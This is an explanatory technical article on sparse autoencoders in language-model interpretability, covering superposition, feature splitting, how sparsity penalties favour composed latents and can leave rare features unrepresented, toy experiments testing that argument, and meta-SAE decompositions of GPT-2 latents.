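# Composed and missing features in sparse autoencoders

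## What a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. Most of these numbers, or neurons, do not stand for a single thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

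### Features as directions

The usual way round this is to look for directions in the space of activations instead of single neurons. On the linear representation hypothesis, a network records a property of the input by adding a particular vector to its activations, scaled by how strongly the property is present:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, each $a_i$ is a direction and each $z_i$ is an amount. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as an amount along a direction. A familiar example is word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the last step, representing the feature, is linear. Whether a text is about tennis may be a complicated function of its words, but the network still stores the result as an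 amount along a direction.

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can do this by training tiny networks to compress synthetic features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, and features that were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the network stored more features than it had dimensions by using directions that were not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm when features are sparse because they are seldom active together.

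Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) state the hypothesis exactly in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They write $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the $M$ directions and at most $K$ entries of $z$ are non-zero for any input. They also require that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ whenever $v$ has at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The difference between two $K$-sparse vectors has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, so this condition guarantees that two different sets of active features never produce the same activation vector, and that the features are in principle recoverable.

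From this they prove a uniqueness result. If every combination of $K$ features occurs in the data, with freely varying strengths, then no other dictionary of the same size that meets the same conditions can reproduce the activations exactly with as few active entries. A smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many. They call the features in this unique dictionary atomic, meaning not composed of simpler features that the network represents. The theorem assumes the hypothesis and does not establish that any language model satisfies it.

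### The autoencoder

Nobody knows $A$ for a real network. An SAE tries to learn it from activations alone, using an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the $n$ numbers of $x$ into $m$ numbers, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. Each of the $m$ units is a latent, and $m$ is the dictionary size, or width. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent: the vector that the latent, when active, adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

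$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the average error from always guessing the mean activation. The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, and authors normally report its average.

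With more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to reconstruct $x$, and only the sparsity requirement, that few latents be active, narrows them down. Stronger algorithms for this kind of problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues did not use them, partly because they worried that such methods might recover features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

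The main versions differ in how they enforce sparsity. In the ReLU version, which Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the activations pushes the rest down. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and zeroes the others, with no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs and, after training, uses one fixed threshold instead. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes values below it and penalises the number of active latents directly.

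Researchers moved away from L1 penalties largely because of shrinkage. An L1 penalty grows with the size of activations as well as their number, so it reduces the activations even of latents that should be active. A fixed $k$ instead gives every token the same number of active latents, even though some tokens carry more information than others. When Bussmann and colleagues let this number vary, their SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

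These changes mostly improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, which is not quite the goal. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every point in the space. Such an SAE would score as well as possible without revealing anything about the network.

Papers use the word "feature" for different things. Bricken and colleagues, like many others, use it for the SAE's units. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for a latent's activation and "concept" for the property in the input. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reserve "latent" for the unit in the SAE's dictionary. This usage seems better because it distinguishes the SAE's latents from the network's features. Whether a given latent matches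 any feature has to be tested.

### "True features" and feature splitting

In 2023, some evidence suggested that an SAE's latents would match the model's features if the dictionary was large enough. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, and tracked how particular latents changed as the dictionary grew. Their best-known example is base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 512 latents, one latent fired on all base64 text. With 4,096, there were three: one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. With 16,384, there were many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

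The splits reflected a distinction that showed in the model's predictions. The letter latent and the digit latent promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to another digit. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to the tokenizer, which merges adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit is rarely followed by another.

They conjectured that there is some idealised set of "true features" that an SAE would return if its dictionary were unlimited, and that smaller dictionaries cover the same features with coarser latents. If that is right, dictionary size mainly sets the level of detail. They had some evidence that latents are more than accidents of training. Across two models with different random seeds, the median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they did not take a position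 on whether networks are really made of features. They also reported that the refinement did not form a strict tree, because latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next. Merging is a problem for the conjecture, because it is what one would see if a larger dictionary were joining features together.

### Two ways to fail

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. An example they credit to Lewis Smith shows how an SAE can fall short of this. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), and every input shows one coloured shape. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on any input. A larger one might learn nine, one for each pairing, with only one active. A latent for a pairing, such as "blue square", is a composed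 latent. Both SAEs can reconstruct the inputs, but the nine-latent version is sparser, so the training objective can favour it. The uniqueness theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg does not apply to this example because no input is red and blue at once, which violates the theorem's condition.

Now suppose an SAE has latents for the three colours, for circle and for square, but none for triangle. Given a blue triangle, it can reconstruct the blue, but most of the information about the triangular shape is left in the reconstruction error. Triangle is then a missing feature, meaning one we have reason to expect but that no latent tracks reliably.

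The word "reliably" matters because a latent for a feature can exist and still fail to fire on some instances of it, for example where a more specific latent fires instead. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar with their main latent for Arabic script. It did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent was active in exactly those places.

The two failures are easy to confuse because a search for a single "triangle" latent fails in both SAEs. In the nine-latent SAE, the best candidate, say "blue triangle", fires on only a third of all triangles if the colours are equally common. But three latents together cover every triangle, so no information is lost, whereas the SAE with no triangle latent of any kind has dropped it. The two cases differ in reconstruction error, but a list of what each latent appears to mean does not separate them.

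### When a feature counts as expected

We can call "triangle" missing only if we have reason to think the network represents triangles. Researchers have relied on synthetic data, probes, and lists of things the model can be shown to have learned for evidence of this.

With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the true features and can therefore measure whether they are recovered. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data because the true features of real networks aren't known. Each feature in their data was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues, in their work on atomic features, count a feature's direction as recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity with it above a threshold. They count the feature's activations as recovered if some latent, suitably thresholded, predicts when the feature is active with a high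 enough F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

In the coloured-shapes example, a lenient threshold on cosine similarity would count a composed latent as a recovered feature. If "blue" and "triangle" are perpendicular and equally strong, the decoder direction for "blue triangle" has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with "triangle". As a detector of triangles, the "blue triangle" latent has perfect precision but a recall of one third, for an F1 of 0.5.

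Experiments on synthetic data can prove that a training method fails or succeeds on features with given statistics, but not that language models have features with those statistics. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results would generalise.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a chosen concept. If a linear probe on the network's own activations can tell French text from English, the distinction is linearly readable from those activations, and researchers can test whether any single latent also separates the two languages. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of single-latent test on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitting a one-variable classifier to every latent for each task and recording the best. Leask and colleagues ran a similar test on eight datasets with SAEs for GPT-2,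 a small language model from 2019, and found that the relation between dictionary size and accuracy varied across datasets. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

I would put more weight on two other weaknesses.

 

A linear probe can accurately detect a combination of features even if the network has no separate feature for that combination. For example, suppose a network represents only the six simple features, each with strength 0 or 1. A probe for "blue square" can add the strengths of "blue" and "square" and check whether the total exceeds 1.5.

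A probe can also find information that the network does not use. Bricken and colleagues raise the equivalent worry about SAEs. Activations carry correlations from the data, so what an SAE learns from activations alone may describe the data rather than the network's computation. They trained an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights, which computes nothing useful, and still got many latents that fired on single tokens. Intervening on the activations can provide evidence that the network uses a latent, which a probe's accuracy cannot. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic-script latent's contribution from the activations, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

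The remaining standard is based on the model's behaviour. A model that can name the chemical elements on request must hold that knowledge somewhere, so one can look for a latent for each element. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger SAE had latents for particular elements that a smaller one lacked. With this standard, researchers can count the missing latents without first training a classifier. However, the model's ability to name the elements proves only that it has the knowledge, not that the knowledge appears at the layer where the SAE was trained or that each element has its own direction. The model might represent lead only as a heavy, toxic metal, in which case an SAE with latents for those three properties and none for lead would not be missing a feature.

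## Why the sparsity penalty rewards combined features

In the coloured-shapes example, an SAE with a latent for every pairing needs one active latent per input, while an SAE with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two. In a February 2024 LessWrong post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024), Demian Till argued that this difference is a general problem for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. In his account, the penalty can cause both composed latents and missing features. It can lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves, and the latents used for these combinations can leave rarer features with no latent.

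### The saving from one combined latent

Suppose a network represents two features, A and B, along perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1, and each has strength 1 whenever it is active. When both are active, the activation vector is $a + b$, and an SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

$$a + b \;=\; 1\cdot a + 1\cdot b \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If A and B have separate latents, each is active at 1, so L0 is 2 and L1, the sum of the activations, is also 2. A combined latent with decoder direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ is active at $\sqrt{2}$, so L0 is 1 and L1 is about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so only the sparsity penalty separates the two solutions, and it favours the combined latent. The comparison assumes that all decoder directions have length 1. L1 training needs some such constraint, because otherwise an SAE could reduce L1 indefinitely by lengthening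 its decoder directions and shrinking its activations.

Combining two features lowers L1 even when they differ in strength. If A has strength $p$ and B has strength $q$, separate latents give an L1 of $p + q$, while a single latent pointing in exactly the right direction gives $\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$, which is always less. For strengths of 1 and 0.5, L1 falls from 1.5 to 1.12. Larger combinations give larger reductions. For $k$ perpendicular features of strength 1, L1 falls from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$ and L0 falls from $k$ to 1.

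Till wrote about L1 penalties, but newer SAE variants also reward combined features. JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents, so replacing two latents with one combined latent halves the penalty, whereas an L1 penalty falls by only 29%. In TopK, a combined latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent that can reduce the error.

### What the encoder has to do

The saving depends on the latents for A and B staying off when the combined latent is on. If all three fired together, the SAE would gain nothing. Till pointed out that the encoder would need biases, and negative weights by which one feature suppresses the other's latent. In the comments on Till's post, a reader asked for actual biases that would work, and another commenter supplied a solution. With $p$ and $q$ as the strengths of A and B, it is:

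$$f_{\text{only A}} = \text{ReLU}(p - q), \qquad f_{\text{only B}} = \text{ReLU}(q - p), \qquad f_{\text{both}} = \text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$$

On the four possible inputs, the latents then take these values:

| Input | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone ($p=1, q=0$) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone ($p=0, q=1$) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B ($p=1, q=1$) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With decoder vectors $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, this SAE reconstructs every input exactly with at most one active latent. (Dividing the third decoder vector by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it length 1, and multiplying that latent's encoder weights and bias by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the reconstruction the same.) The "only A" latent projects the activations onto $a - b$ but adds a multiple of $a$ to the reconstruction, so the encoder and decoder weights must differ, as Till assumed they could.

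TopK does not need the negative weights. Suppose $k$ is 1 and each latent's score is the projection of the activation vector onto its decoder direction. When A is active alone, its latent scores 1 and the combined latent scores 0.71, so TopK keeps A's latent. When both features are active, the separate latents score 1 each and the combined latent scores 1.41, so TopK keeps the combined one.

The ReLU solution works because every active feature has strength exactly 1. If A is active alone at strength 2, then "only A" fires at 2 and "both" fires at 1, so the SAE returns $3a + b$ instead of $2a$. If A and B are both active at strength 0.5, no latent fires. Changing the weights and threshold can help only if strengths don't vary too much. Suppose each feature's strength, when active, varies between $m$ and $M$. A "both" latent with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and threshold $\theta$ must not fire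 on the strongest single feature, so $w_A M \le \theta$ and $w_B M \le \theta$. It must also fire on the weakest pair, so $(w_A + w_B)\,m > \theta$. These conditions can all hold only if $2m > M$. If strengths vary by a factor of two or more, no single ReLU latent can fire exactly when A and B are both active.

In principle, the SAE could still get some of the L1 saving, $(2-\sqrt{2})\min(p,q)$, if the combined latent represented the part that A and B have in common and a simple latent represented the surplus of the stronger feature. But a ReLU latent cannot compute the smaller of two varying numbers, so the SAE can only approximate this split. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) describes one such approximation in a related setting. When the relative strengths of features that occur together vary, a latent for one of them sometimes fires weakly instead of staying off.

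If this analysis is right, combining features should reduce the sparsity penalty most easily when the features are simply present or absent, and less easily when their strengths vary widely. The uniqueness theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assumes, among other conditions, that feature strengths vary freely.

### How a combination displaces a rare feature

Till's second claim concerns an SAE with too few latents to represent everything. He imagined a network with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features A and B are common and often occur together, while C is rare. The SAE could learn one latent per feature, or it could learn latents for "only A", "only B" and "both A and B" and leave C unrepresented.

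Till did not quantify the trade-off, but it is easy to calculate if all three features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. A latent that represents something of strength $s$ activates at the value $f$ that minimises $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = s - \lambda/2$. The shortfall of $\lambda/2$ is the shrinkage that L1 penalties cause. The resulting loss is $\lambda s - \lambda^2/4$.

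With $\lambda = 0.2$, a single feature costs 0.19. When A and B occur together, two separate latents cost 0.38 and one combined latent, with $s = \sqrt{2}$, costs about 0.273. The combination therefore saves about 0.107 each time. When C occurs and has no latent, the squared error is 1 instead of a total loss of 0.19, so leaving C out costs 0.81 each time. Inputs with only A or only B cost the same in both SAEs. The SAE with the combined latent has the lower loss when

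$$0.107 \times P(\text{A and B}) \;>\; 0.81 \times P(\text{C})$$

that is, once A and B occur together about 7.6 times as often as C occurs. If the pair appears on 1% of inputs, a feature that appears on fewer than about 0.13% of inputs loses its latent.

An obvious remedy is a weaker penalty, but it only moves the threshold:

| L1 weight $\lambda$ | Saved per co-occurrence of A and B | Cost per occurrence of unrepresented C | How many times as common the pair must be |
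|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.951 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.903 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.810 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.563 | 2.4 |

Even a ratio of 33 may be easy to reach in language, where some properties of text are thousands of times as common as others. The required ratio is also lower when the missing feature is weak. If C has strength 0.5, leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.16 at $\lambda = 0.2$, and the pair needs to be just 1.5 times as common as C. These figures compare only two of the solutions available to a three-latent SAE, so they show when the combination has a lower loss than one latent per feature, but not that training will find it.

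Till doubted that any value of $\lambda$ would avoid the problem, because a penalty weak enough to remove the incentive might also be too weak to separate the features. Conjecture's earlier interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, provides evidence against this. It tested L1 autoencoders on synthetic data with twice as many features as dimensions, where the features were correlated and differed in frequency, as Till's argument requires. The autoencoders recovered the features well across an almost tenfold range of penalties, and still did so with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the number of features.

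However, the score that Conjecture used could not have detected much of what worried Till. It averages each true feature's similarity to its closest decoder direction. Latents that are not the best match for any feature do not affect the score, so an SAE could learn every feature plus hundreds of combinations and still get a perfect score. The average could also hide the loss of a few rare features. More recently, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reported that BatchTopK SAEs mix features when L0 is too low or too high. It also reported that in toy models its method can find the correct value in between, so these models, at least, can have the sweet spot that Till thought unlikely.

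A larger dictionary, the other obvious remedy, may not recover the missing features. In Till's example, a fourth latent would presumably represent C if A and B always occurred in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, one combined direction cannot match every case where A and B occur together, and the fourth latent may instead represent a second combination, with more of A and less of B. Till expected the same in real networks, where many groups of features occur together at many relative strengths. Even a dictionary large enough for all the common combinations and all the rare features would contain many similar latents, with no labels to distinguish the simple ones from the composed ones.

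### How many combinations there are

Representing $n$ colours and $m$ shapes separately takes $n + m$ latents, while giving each pairing its own latent takes $n \times m$. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes to contrast these two kinds of code in neural networks, and argues that the separate code is much better for interpretability because a person can understand a system through a modest number of independent parts, even when they combine in exponentially many ways.

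Two colours and two shapes give four simple features and four pairings. Ten of each give 20 simple features and 100 pairings, and a hundred of each give 200 and 10,000. With ten colours, ten shapes and 20 latents, an SAE could represent every simple feature or only a fifth of the pairings. If all pairings are equally common, the simple features are clearly the better use of the latents.

This gives a narrow SAE some protection against composed latents, but the protection weakens as the dictionary grows. With 100 latents, there is room for every pairing. The protection also weakens when some pairings are more common than others, because the SAE can give latents to the few most frequent combinations and represent the rest through their parts.

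Till used this to reinterpret feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose in their 512-latent SAE. In the 16,384-latent SAE, they found two latents for "the" in mathematics, one especially in complex analysis and the other especially in topology and abstract algebra. They conjectured that there were ever finer "true features", but Till suggested that the network might represent only "the", "mathematical prose" and the individual topics. A small SAE would then learn the most common combination, and a larger one would use its extra latents for rarer combinations with more parts. If the combinations covered nearly every occurrence of "the", the SAE might have no latent for the word itself.

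If this reading is right, related latents should have overlapping decoder directions. For example, if the directions for "the", "mathematics" and "physics" are equally strong and perpendicular, the directions for "the in mathematics" and "the in physics" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. One commenter on Till's post compared each decoder direction in an SAE for GPT-2 with its nearest neighbour and found them much closer together than random directions would be. This result fits Till's explanation, but it also fits that of Bricken and colleagues, since a network might really have many narrow features that lie close together.

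### The toy experiment

Three weeks after Till's post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on synthetic data, using a design based on Olah's colours and shapes. The data had two sets of two features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$. Every input contained one feature from each set, and all four pairings were equally common. The features' strengths lay between 0 and 1, and those of the two active features were always equal in one dataset and independent in another.

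They first trained a toy network like the one Elhage and colleagues used, with two hidden dimensions for the four features. The network stored $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions along the other. This works because the members of a set never occur together. They then trained SAEs on the hidden activations with an L1 penalty. An SAE's decoder directions would lie along the axes if it recovered the four features, and along the diagonals if it learned pairings.

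With equal strengths, most decoder directions were off the axes. Anders and colleagues showed five runs at one setting, and only one run found any of the labelled features, the four they had put into the data. They then varied the learning rate and the L1 weight, each over a factor of 100, with five runs at each setting. Only one setting produced a run that mostly recovered the labelled features. Its L1 weight was low, and they suspected that the penalty was too weak to enforce sparsity at all.

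The composed latents were cleaner when the strengths were independent, with the SAEs learning almost perfect pairings at nearly every setting. Some runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty learned the labelled features, but other runs at the same settings learned pairings and reached a lower loss. So in this dataset the SAEs learned pairings because the training objective favored them, not merely because training got stuck.

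Anders and colleagues recognised that if every input contains a pair, the pair might be the natural unit. They therefore ran a version in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature, so that each feature appeared alone three times as often as each pairing. (They also tried 50%.) More SAEs found the labelled features, but many did not, and no learning rate or L1 weight reliably produced them.

### The failed cosine penalty

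To discourage combined latents, Till proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises cosine similarity between decoder directions. A combined latent's direction overlaps with those of both simple latents, so the term would penalise it. Anders and colleagues tried two versions, and neither helped.

The first version penalised the average cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. This average depends only on the angles between latents, so rotating them all by 45 degrees does not change the penalty. Four directions along the diagonals therefore have the same average as four along the axes, and it is the lowest possible for four directions in a plane.

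The second version penalised the average absolute similarity. Some SAEs again learned the diagonals, while in others, two decoder directions collapsed onto each other. Under this penalty, a collapsed direction could not easily move away. With another direction at 0 degrees and two at 90, its absolute similarities add up to 1. To reach an unoccupied direction, it has to pass a point where its angles to the others are 45, 45 and 135 degrees, and the sum rises to about 2.1.

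The test was harsh for Till's proposal, because four directions in two dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. Real activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Anders and colleagues said that the penalty might still help there. A commenter on Till's post had already quickly tried the penalty with 8,192 latents on a one-layer language model. Penalising cosine similarity lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. Till had said that a large drop would count against the assumption that features are nearly perpendicular, so the small drop was mildly encouraging, but it did not show that the resulting latents were any simpler. Later methods, including OrtSAE, have developed the idea. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes OrtSAE as separating all pairs of decoder directions uniformly.

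### Were the labelled features the real ones?

Two commenters questioned whether the toy SAEs had failed. Ali Shehper pointed out that many pairs of perpendicular axes describe the same plane, and that the SAE was trained only on points in that plane. The training data didn't indicate which axes the experimenters had in mind. He thought the SAEs had succeeded, since they found four directions that could describe all the data.

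The second commenter thought the problem was worse because the data did favour certain axes, which lay 45 degrees from the labelled ones. When the two active features have equal strengths, every point lies on a diagonal. An SAE aligned with the diagonals activates one latent for each point, at $\sqrt{2}$ times the strength of either feature, while one aligned with the labelled features activates two latents, whose activations total twice that strength. The commenter called the diagonals the data's principal components, which is loose because both datasets vary equally in every direction. The comparison of L1 penalties is correct, however, and can be extended to the other datasets.

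Let $u$ and $v$ be a point's coordinates along the labelled axes. Latents along those axes reconstruct it at an L1 cost of $|u| + |v|$, and latents along the diagonals at a cost of $\sqrt{2}\max(|u|,|v|)$. If the network stores all four features at equal length, the average costs are:

| Data | Latents on labelled axes | Latents on diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
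| Always a pair, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Single feature on 75% of inputs, independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The diagonals incur a smaller penalty in both datasets that contain only pairs, so the SAEs learned what their objective rewards. But the labelled axes incur a smaller penalty once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature, as they do in the version with 75% single features. Anders and colleagues blamed the L1 penalty for the composed latents in these runs too, but this calculation suggests that, at least when the penalty is weak, training failed to find the better solution. Till had noticed such failures in the first dataset, where few settings came close to the perfectly diagonal solution that he thought optimal. He suspected that SAEs with so few parameters were getting stuck.

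Evan Anders agreed with the second commenter that the real features of the first dataset were not the ones he had labelled, so the SAE was not really learning composed features there. He wished he had gone straight to the dataset with independent strengths, whose result had surprised him but which he now understood. He also no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the question. But he did not accept that a rotated set of directions would be harmless in a language model, because an SAE with separate latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C gives no obvious way to get back to "the".

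Another argument for the labelled features, which the comments did not make, comes from the toy network's output layer. This layer reconstructs $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ separately and reads each one along its own direction. By that standard, the labelled features are the ones the network uses, and the pairings are composed. The SAE cannot learn this because it receives only the hidden activations. Commenters on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) discussed the same difficulty for real networks. One argued that an observer could in principle notice from the activations that a space divides into independent parts. Another replied that this would not establish whether the model itself treats the parts separately.

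Anders and colleagues' experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than their paper's title makes. When the data consist of pairs, an L1 penalty can favor SAE latents for the pairs over latents for the directions the network reads out. The experiment gives no good evidence that the penalty produces composed latents when features mostly occur alone.

### A cleaner test

*Broken Latents*, published in December 2024 by chanind (a LessWrong username) and Till, provided better evidence. It used four perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 20% of inputs, independently of the others and always at strength 1. Any two features therefore occurred together only by chance, on 4% of inputs, and the objection about diagonal axes does not apply.

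An SAE trained with an L1 penalty and eight latents, twice as many as it needed, learned the four features but also a latent for the combination of two of them. When those two features occurred together, the combined latent fired and the separate ones stayed off, as in Till's argument. Of the remaining three latents, two never fired and one was a duplicate.

chanind and Till then repeated the experiment with tied weights, so that the encoder had to use the same directions as the decoder. The combined latent disappeared: four latents matched the four features, and the other four never fired. This supports the account of the mechanism, because an encoder with tied weights cannot suppress A's latent when B is active without also subtracting B from the reconstruction.

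The experiment is small, and it uses constant feature strengths, which are the easiest case for a combined latent. Even so, the SAE learned a combined latent for only one of the six possible pairs, although it had latents to spare. The sparsity incentive was enough to produce that latent even though the features were uncorrelated.

Neither of these results demonstrates Till's other claim, that combinations push out rare features. In the experiment by Anders and colleagues, the four composed directions still spanned the whole plane. Because $y_1$ and $y_2$ point in opposite directions, averaging "$x_1$ and $y_1$" with "$x_1$ and $y_2$" gives exactly $x_1$. Shehper pointed this out, and Anders agreed. Till replied that he expected features to go missing only when some were much rarer than others, a condition the experiment did not include.

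chanind and Till did test an SAE that was too small, with five latents for 20 independent features. It learned no combinations. It recovered exactly the five features with the highest product of frequency and squared strength, which are the ones whose loss would add most to the reconstruction error. But those features had strengths between 12 and 16. Omitting a feature costs roughly the square of its strength, whereas the L1 saving from a combination grows only in proportion to strength, so a small penalty had little chance of displacing any of them.

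## Composed latents in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare latents against, so Leask and colleagues looked for signs of composition in the SAE's own decoder. Suppose the decoder direction for "blue square" is the sum of one for "blue" and one for "square", and the directions for "blue circle" and "blue triangle" contain the same "blue" part. A second sparse decomposition, applied to the decoder directions, should then separate out the shared parts.

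### A second autoencoder

They call the second autoencoder a meta-SAE. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), largely the same group, had introduced it in a blog post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. The method starts from an ordinary SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The activations then drop out of the procedure. The 49,152 decoder directions, each a list of 768 numbers, become the training examples for the meta-SAE, which approximates each one as a sparse sum:

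$$d_i \;\approx\; b + \sum_{j=1}^{2304} g_j(d_i)\, m_j$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $b$ is a bias, the $m_j$ are the directions of 2,304 meta-latents, and the $g_j$ are coefficients, nearly all zero. Leask and colleagues used BatchTopK, with an average of four active meta-latents per latent.

This second stage takes no text as input, so the only way to interpret a meta-latent is to look at the latents that use it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first described each SAE latent from passages that activate it, then described what the latents sharing a meta-latent had in common.

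The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, which is much more than chance. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 other random directions would explain only about 5%, and training would raise that figure somewhat but not near 55%. So the decoder directions share a lot of structure, but the approximation is rough. If the directions have length 1 and their average is close to zero, a typical reconstruction points about 42 degrees away from the direction it should reproduce.

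### The parts of "Einstein"

The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Leask and colleagues list six meta-latents for it: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

Four of these are what a person might give as a short description of Einstein. Electricity is odd, since he is known for relativity. Bussmann and colleagues suggested that this is because relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts. With only 2,304 meta-latents, the nearest shared direction to "physics" may be one that GPT-4o-mini labels "electricity" because most of the latents using it concern electricity. The capital E describes Einstein's name rather than the man, but a language model has to predict text, and spelling is a property of that text. A latent for rugby likewise has a part for words starting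 with R, alongside parts for sports and for Ireland.

The meta-SAE splits the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These three parts describe Apple's iOS just as well. Any difference between Android and iOS in the latent's direction is therefore either in the amounts of the three parts or in what the meta-SAE failed to reconstruct.

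To test the decompositions more systematically, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly sampled latents, where guessing would give 20%. This is decent evidence that the meta-latents are usually relevant to the latent, but weaker evidence that they add up to it, because the four wrong answers were random latents. For example, "science, German, famous people" is enough to pick Einstein over a latent for commas in lists, but might not be enough to pick him over Max Planck. The test is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o-mini had described each meta-latent based partly on the latent being tested.

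### From "decomposes" to "not atomic"

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger SAEs are often not atomic. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, in line with the toy results. The conclusion may well be right for many latents, but the meta-SAE would also produce sensible decompositions of latents that are atomic.

Suppose GPT-2 had a separate feature for each of 100 scientists, and that their directions shared a common part because the scientists appear in similar contexts:

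$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,s + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,u_i$$

Here $s$ is the common part, each $u_i$ is unique to one scientist, and all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A single meta-latent along $s$ explains half of every direction. Explaining the other half would take 100 more meta-latents, each useful for only one latent. A meta-SAE with too few meta-latents to do this would learn $s$, include "scientist" in the decomposition of every one of these latents, and leave the rest as error.

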